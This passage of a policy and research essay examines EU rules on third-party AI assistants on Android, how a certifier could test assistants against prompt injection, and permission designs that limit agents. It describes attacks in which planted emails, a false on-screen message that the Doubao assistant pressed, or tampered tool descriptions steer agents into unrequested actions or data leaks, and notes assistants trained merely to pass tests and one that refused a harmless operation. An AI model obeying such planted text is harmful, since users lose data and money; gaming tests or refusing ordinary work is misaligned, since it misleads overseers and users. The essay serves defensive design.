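The final measures also make Google's compliance harder to observe. The April draft often required a specific API, which any outside developer could call and test. In several places the July text requires only that rivals be able to achieve a result, so the Commission may have to compare how Gemini and its competitors perform in practice. The draft also required Google to supply public versions of five kinds of progress report. Google must now supply one automatically only for the final report on each feature, and for the others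 only when the Commission asks. This will give less information to competitors, who are the most likely to notice a problem.

In March 2025 the Commission was much stricter with Apple when it specified how iOS must work with other companies' connected devices, such as watches and headphones. It decided that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It also concluded from the law's history that legislators had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for refusing access, leaving only the integrity of the system. Apple could not refuse companies access for lack of trust, because trust was "a subjective assessment" that nobody outside Apple could verify. Yet the conditions for Android include whether a developer stays alert to new vulnerabilities, which comes close to letting Google decide based on trust.

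According to the commentary, the most likely explanation is that the Commission sees AI agents as a different sort of risk from headphones. If so, the Commission has a good point, because an assistant, unlike headphones, can read an email from a stranger and then decide to order a car. It can harm the user's interests even when its developer is honest and its code is exactly as signed. Some assessment of its behaviour therefore seems justified, but that doesn't explain why Google should run it.

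EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a think-tank briefing published before the decision, proposes an alternative in which every assistant would get ordinary app-level access but would need certification under the Cyber Resilience Act for deep system access. Google would no longer set the standard. But certification under a general product-security law may not test for prompt injection in detail, and Google knows more than most certifiers about how people attack assistants on Android.

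### What a test could measure

Phones already grant access based on who signed an app, what the app is for and whether the user agrees. EU certification also assesses the assistant itself, including how well it resists attack.

Google's own guidance on agent security names rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as the key risks, so a certifier could start by testing for those. It could plant instructions in emails, invitations and restaurant descriptions, give the assistant ordinary tasks, and count how often it does something the user didn't ask for or passes on data the task didn't need. Google also warns that an agent may respond differently to the same input, so the certifier would have to repeat each attack many times.

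Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Suppose an assistant resists all n attempts, and treat the attempts as independent. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate p that still fits this result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p ≈ 3/n

The cross-app attack study by Wu and colleagues used 83 scenarios. An assistant that passed 83 trials could still fail 3.6% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would require about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even then, if a million users each faced one such attack, as many as 1,000 attacks could still succeed.

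The calculation covers only the attacks in the test, while real attackers will look for others. If Google publishes the test attacks, developers can train their assistants to pass the test without making them much safer, but if Google keeps the attacks secret, a rejected competitor can't tell whether the test was fair. An independent certifier could keep the attacks secret and still show them to the appeal body, which is a strong argument for using outside certifiers for this testing.

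A certifier also has to measure whether the assistant remains useful, because an assistant that refuses every request would never leak anything. The requirement for advanced reasoning may exclude the least useful assistants, but a pass mark should combine resistance to attack with the share of tasks completed.

The test could be narrower if Android itself enforced more rules. A certifier should concentrate on behavior that Computer Control leaves to the model, such as stopping before a payment and ignoring a stranger's instructions. It needn't test whether an assistant stays within a session's six-app limit, because Android enforces that limit. A rule that Android enforces on every assistant also gives Google no discretion over which competitors get access.

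Updates could undermine any assessment result, because an assistant's maker can replace the model on its servers without changing the app on the phone. A certificate for the old model is weak evidence about the new one. Repeating a four-week assessment for every update would leave rivals permanently behind Gemini. It would be more practical to run a faster automatic retest after each update and repeat the full assessment only when the results change noticeably.

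Gemini should be tested against the same eligibility conditions as rival assistants. The Commission describes these conditions as a way to limit third parties' access, and its Q&A includes no requirement that Google's assistant meet them. If Google sets a pass mark for competitors, it should publish Gemini's score so that a rival that fails can see whether Gemini would have passed.

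## Proposals for permissions tied to tasks

A certifier would have less to test if an assistant could access only what the current request requires. Several research groups have designed permissions that work this way. The idea goes back at least to 2012, when the main worry was apps that requested too much access.

### When pressing a button grants access

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed replacing most permission prompts with the user's ordinary actions. In this design, a photo app reserves space on its screen, and the operating system draws a trusted camera button there, called an access control gadget. When the user presses it, a system program takes one photo and gives it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it can't take another photo later, when the phone is pointing at something else.

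The system also has to verify that a person saw and pressed the button. It activates the button only after the whole button has been visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds. It accepts input only from the hardware, so an assistant's simulated tap would not grant any permission.

The researchers built the design into an experimental operating system. They calculated that it would have prevented 36 of 44 known Chrome flaws involving access to users' data and devices, and 25 of 26 in Firefox. Of the 100 popular Android apps they examined, 95 could work without permanent access to any sensitive resource. In a survey of 186 people, most already believed that an app couldn't use the camera or send a text until they pressed the relevant button, so the design would have made phones work the way most respondents assumed they did. Android 17's location button follows a similar principle.

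### From a button to a sentence

The 2012 design also allowed for speech. The program in charge of the camera could register the phrase "Take a picture", and the system would treat it like a press of the camera button. The phrase identifies one resource, the camera, and the system needs no further instructions because the photo goes immediately to the app the person is using.

"Book a ride to the airport" is a much vaguer grant of permission. It doesn't specify which airport, which ride company, what price, or how much of the user's email the assistant may read to find out. The model fills in these details, so the user grants whatever permissions the model infers from the request.

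In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose that the system authorize only the specific operations a task implies. Web services today typically let a program make transfers in general, even when the user has asked it only to transfer $100 to Bob. The *PAuth* approach works best when the user's request contains the details. The airport request contains no price or terminal, and the terminal has to come from an email someone else wrote.

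### A kernel between the planner and the apps

Aura, a design from Tsinghua University, is meant to limit what a model can do with such a request. In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) began by attacking the first Doubao phone. In one test, a malicious app that already had accessibility access put a false message on the hidden display where Doubao was working, and Doubao pressed the button in the message. The phone's owner would not have seen the message, because it never appeared on the ordinary screen.

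Aura divides the assistant's work between a system agent and a separate agent for each app. The system agent interprets the request and plans the steps, but can't operate other companies' apps. Each app's agent runs in a sandbox and receives only the details it needs. All messages between the agents pass through an agent kernel, a protected part of the operating system that loads only if the phone's hardware confirms that nobody has altered it.

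Every agent has an identity card, signed by a central registry, that sets the most it may ever request. For each step, a language model works out the permissions the step needs. The kernel then checks that

P ⊆ S

where P is the set of permissions for this step and S is the set on the card. If P contains anything outside S, the kernel refuses. If P is within S but the agent doesn't yet hold the permission, the kernel asks the user. It also pauses sensitive operations, such as payments or reading contacts, and blocks connections to any server that isn't on the card. None of these checks depends on a model resisting an attack, although a model still writes P.

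The researchers compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from an existing safety test for phone agents.

| | Doubao, standard | Doubao, pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 26 of 35 | 27 of 35 | 33 of 35 |
| Risky tasks in which the assistant did the harmful thing | 19 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Average time per ordinary task | 441 seconds | 513 seconds | 69 seconds |

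The comparison is biased toward Aura, which ran on a simulated phone with mock app functions, while Doubao had to navigate real screens. Almost any assistant would be faster and more reliable if it could call app functions instead of navigating screens.

The safety result is also weaker evidence for the kernel's fixed rules than it looks. Only ten of the risky tasks involved prompt injection, and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten. Aura's advantage came from the other 35, which mostly required the assistant to recognise harmful or private content. In one case, the user asked the assistant to forward a memo that contained a passcode and a warning not to include it. Doubao sent the passcode, while Aura blocked the message because a second language model compared it with the warning. This supports having a second model check the first, but it is little evidence of how well the identity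 cards would resist an attacker.

The second model also has drawbacks. One of Aura's two failures on ordinary tasks occurred because it rejected a harmless operation. Aura also needs every participating company to supply an agent for its app, and it needs someone to run the registry. Zou and colleagues assign the registry to operating system vendors, phone makers and other interested parties, which would raise the same conflict of interest as Google's control over certification in Europe.

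### Android's manifest, moved to agent tools

A permission limits an agent only if the agent can't get around the check. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined ran their file access checks at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who compromised that code could also reach the checks.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses an approach taken from Android to restrict MCP servers from the outside. These servers are programs that supply agents with tools through the Model Context Protocol. On a desktop computer, they usually run with all the rights of the agent that starts them, much as desktop programs did before phones introduced sandboxes. AgentBound gives each server a manifest that lists general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user narrows these to a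 particular folder or website. The server then runs in an isolated container that blocks everything else.

A tampered tool description could lead the agent to try to erase a user's files and send their contents to a stranger's website. Both actions would fail even if the model did not detect the attack, because the container can only read the folder holding those files and cannot connect to that website.

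The researchers had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. Enforcement added an average of 0.6 milliseconds, so speed is no objection. The manifests are the weaker part. If an errand used three tools and errors were independent, the chance that all three manifests were right would be

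0.809³ ≈ 0.53

Errors in a manifest are more tolerable than errors in a permission that a model writes anew for each request, because a developer can correct the manifest once for all users.

Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound can't stop misuse within the limits it sets. A ride-booking tool that can contact only the ride company couldn't send the user's email to a stranger, but it could put the whole email in the note to the driver. They designed AgentBound for desktop computers, and it would add less to phones, which already have the sandbox and the manifest. Its main addition there would be letting the user narrow a capability to a named place.

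### Following the data

To keep the email out of the driver's note, the system must track information after an app releases it, which computer scientists call information flow control. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes labels that record where each piece of information came from and stay with it from input, through the model's reasoning, to the tool that uses it. It also blocks tool calls that exceed their declared permissions, and its design assumes that anything outside a small trusted core may be compromised.

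Aura contains a simple version with two labels, which Zou and colleagues describe in more detail. The user's own words are "verified", and anything from a website, another company's app or the clipboard is "tainted". If the model produces something new from several pieces of information, the result takes the worst label among them. Writing 0 for verified and 1 for tainted,

L(result) = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

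The kernel won't let a tainted value into a sensitive operation until a person approves it.

On the airport trip, "Terminal 2" is tainted because it comes from an email. The pickup time is tainted too, because the assistant worked it out from the departure time. The kernel would stop before the paid booking and show the user both values. That prompt is well placed, but a language model processes its whole list of messages at once, so after it has opened one email, almost everything it writes could be labeled tainted. The kernel would then prompt the user at nearly every sensitive step, and the user would stop reading the prompts.

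Aura's published results cover the system as a whole, so they don't show how much the labels contribute. In the cross-app study by Wu, Peng and colleagues, the attacker succeeded in about two-thirds of runs despite a check on which data flows the task allowed. The labels also record only where information came from, so the system needs a separate rule for where it may go.

Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, explain why ordinary permissions don't supply that rule. Letting an assistant read the calendar doesn't settle whether it may combine an appointment with an email, keep a conclusion drawn from the two, or put that conclusion in a message later. A street address from a calendar entry and a surname from an email could together reveal that the user is seeing a cancer specialist, a fact stored in neither app. Running the model on the phone doesn't protect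 the user if the assistant then mentions the appointment to their employer.

Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, treat summaries and inferred facts as private data in their own right. They scored the public documentation of Apple's private cloud, Microsoft's Recall and two on-device AI systems on a scale from 0 to 3. All four reached only level 1 for limiting data to the task and for keeping data from different areas of life separate. Chung and Badhe didn't test how the products behave or assess complete assistants such as Siri. Still, a company that has written a precise rule about inferences has good reason to publish it.

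### What to ask a person

Some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email asking an assistant to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and no rule about email can determine which.

Roesner and Kohno, two of the researchers behind the 2012 buttons, also worked on Janus, a platform for building and comparing ways to involve users in an agent's permission decisions. The researchers built six permission assistants and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input made the agents considerably safer, and AI help with decisions could reduce the effort for users. No design did best in every case, and the results depended on whether the simulated users grew tired of answering.

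That last finding is the most useful for phones, because a design that works for a patient user may fail for one who has already answered 40 questions that day. Tests with simulated users are easy to run and repeat, but they can't show how quickly real people tire of answering.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that one of the six assistants tested turned a single answer into a broader rule. The tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not suit a later one. For example, someone who forwards reunion details to a cousin hasn't agreed to forward everything the cousin asks for.

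Users therefore need to be able to change their minds. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and found that few let people edit or withdraw a permission they had given. Most of the five commercial agents it examined did better, but they tended to offer only AI safeguards as an alternative to constant prompts, and users couldn't always control these safeguards.

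### Effects that the approval leaves out

Even when a user considers a permission request carefully, the approval may not cover everything that follows. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that ask before running a command. A user might approve the installation of a software package, and the exact command would be recorded. But the installation may also run other programs that change files or contact a server, and these aren't in the record. The researchers call this approval laundering. It can happen without an attacker, and the command would have the same effects if a person typed it.

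They compared 111 approvals with what then happened. The text of 40 approvals left out at least one kind of effect that occurred. That number fell to 17 after accounting for what such commands generally do, and to 13 after also accounting for information available in the project beforehand.

In a test on 17 workflows, predicting effects in advance cut the number of missing effects from ten to three, but it also led to many more approval requests. The accompanying policy required a second approval in 17 of 18 cases, and in nine of those the command had no new kind of effect. A stricter rule required a second approval in only seven cases, but it allowed two of the seven cases with an incomplete original record to proceed without one.

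The study didn't cover phones, where the same gap could appear inside an app. Approving a fare may also start a trial membership or save the user's home address with the ride company. The phone can't predict these effects from a tap on "Confirm". It could if the ride company's booking function had to declare its side effects and the phone treated any undeclared charge as unapproved.

### A permission for the airport trip

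These designs supply most of the parts of a task-scoped permission. The table shows an example, with invented figures, for the request "Find my flight in my email, book a ride to the airport, and text Ana when I leave."

| Part | Terms | What the phone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | The mail app, one ride app and the messaging app | Each app's signature |
| Data fields | Date, departure time, airport and terminal from the airline's confirmation; the pickup address; Ana's number | The fields each app returns |
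| Permitted flows | Airport, terminal, pickup address and pickup time to the ride app; Ana's number and an agreed text to the messaging app | The contents of each field the assistant fills in |
| Actions | One mail search, one booking, one text | A count |
| Spending limit | $60, including fees | The price, if the ride app reports it before booking |
| Expiry | Mail access ends when the assistant has the flight details; booking access ends with the booking; the text lapses at 18:40, when the flight leaves | The clock and the count |
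| Confirmation | Before the booking, on a screen showing the airport, terminal, time, price, source email and text to Ana | A press that software can't simulate |

The user would see only the last row. The request itself is a reasonable basis for searching the mail. By the time the screen appears, the assistant has found the details missing from the request, and it asks one question to cover both the payment and the text.

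The ride app receives a pickup time of 15:30 but not the flight's departure time. The "terminal" field accepts only a terminal, and the note to the driver stays empty, so neither can pass the doctor's email to the app.

In 2012, Roesner and colleagues proposed a button for scheduled access that fits the condition "when I leave". A user could schedule a text to be sent when the phone reached or left a certain place. The phone would store the approved text and detect the departure itself, so the assistant could shut down after the booking. The assistant would need neither continuous access to the user's location nor permission to text Ana later.

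This permission wouldn't stop a forged airline email from sending the user to the wrong terminal, because a request with the forged terminal would still be valid in every field. The confirmation screen gives the user a chance to notice the error, particularly if it shows who sent the email. The permission also depends heavily on structured actions. If the assistant works through the ride app's ordinary screens, the phone can still limit the apps and the time, but it can't reliably read the price or tell the terminal field from the driver's note.

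### When the flight moves

Suppose the airline emails at two o'clock to say that the flight now leaves at 21:10. If the assistant hasn't yet searched the mail, nothing needs to change, because it will find the new time and show it on the confirmation screen.

If the assistant has already booked the car, its access to the mail has ended and it will never receive the message. The permission has worked as written, but the user is on the way to the airport two and a half hours too early. A longer expiry would fix this but would leave the mailbox open all afternoon. It would be better for the mail app to check for further messages about the flight booking and pass on only a changed time or terminal.

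The assistant then needs to change the ride, which the permission doesn't allow, and the later car costs $75. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a suitable rule. A separate model turns the user's original request into a policy with one entry for each tool, and a checker responds to every call with "allow", "require confirmation" or "deny". As one agent hands work to another, the policy may become narrower but never wider. On the phone, the assistant could drop the text to Ana from its plan without asking, but it couldn't raise its own spending limit by $15 for the later car.

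A bare refusal would leave the user without a car. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access-control system in which a refusal also shows which permission is missing. The assistant could therefore ask, "Your flight has moved to 21:10. Change the car to 18:00 for $75?" The user's answer should apply only to this booking, because a standing $75 limit would be the kind of broad rule that caused trouble in Janus.

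An attacker could also exploit such questions, because a fake delay notice is a plausible excuse for asking for more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, who cared whether an action matched their intent, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The study recommends keeping an agent's limits in place when its plan changes. For the airport trip, the second question should therefore identify the email behind the change, and the original $60 limit should hold until the user answers.

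### Who would write the permission

The researchers mostly agree that users won't fill in a seven-row table to order a taxi, and none of these designs requires it. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues derive the grant from the task, Aura and *MasDrift* have a model write it, and Wu and colleagues would predict it from the user's past choices.

A harder objection is that the model may write the wrong permission. It could choose the wrong one of two airports, or include the whole mailbox because that makes the task easier. Aura guards against this with the identity card, which no model can change. But the same card covers all of an app's tasks. A messaging app has to be able to text anyone, so its card would permit a text to the wrong Ana.

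*MasDrift* handles attackers better because the model writes the policy from the user's request and the list of tools. If it does this before opening any email, a stranger's text can't influence the policy. The model can still misunderstand the user, and fixed rules would then enforce that mistake consistently. The best protection is for the system to enforce a few terms whatever the model writes, such as a confirmation before any payment and an expiry for every grant.

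### Whether apps would take part

AgentBound needs no changes to the servers it restricts, but a phone can't enforce limits on price or data fields without help from the apps. Zou and colleagues argue that companies would gain from cooperating. In their view, screen automation bypasses companies' advertising and takes data they would rather not share, whereas an app with its own agent could compete for the user's request and control what data it releases.

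The technical work seems manageable. Roesner and colleagues adapted Microsoft Word to their buttons with about 145 lines of code, and a browser with about 450. The commercial problem is much larger. WeChat is willing to open services to AI through its own interface but has refused Doubao, which suggests that some large companies will cooperate only on terms they set.

Phone makers could introduce part of the permission without waiting for ride companies. Android's Computer Control already limits a session to named apps and keeps the assistant from interacting with runtime permission prompts. Google could add an expiry time that the user can see and a confirmation screen that assistants cannot operate. The spending limit would have to wait until ride companies report their prices in a form the phone can check.
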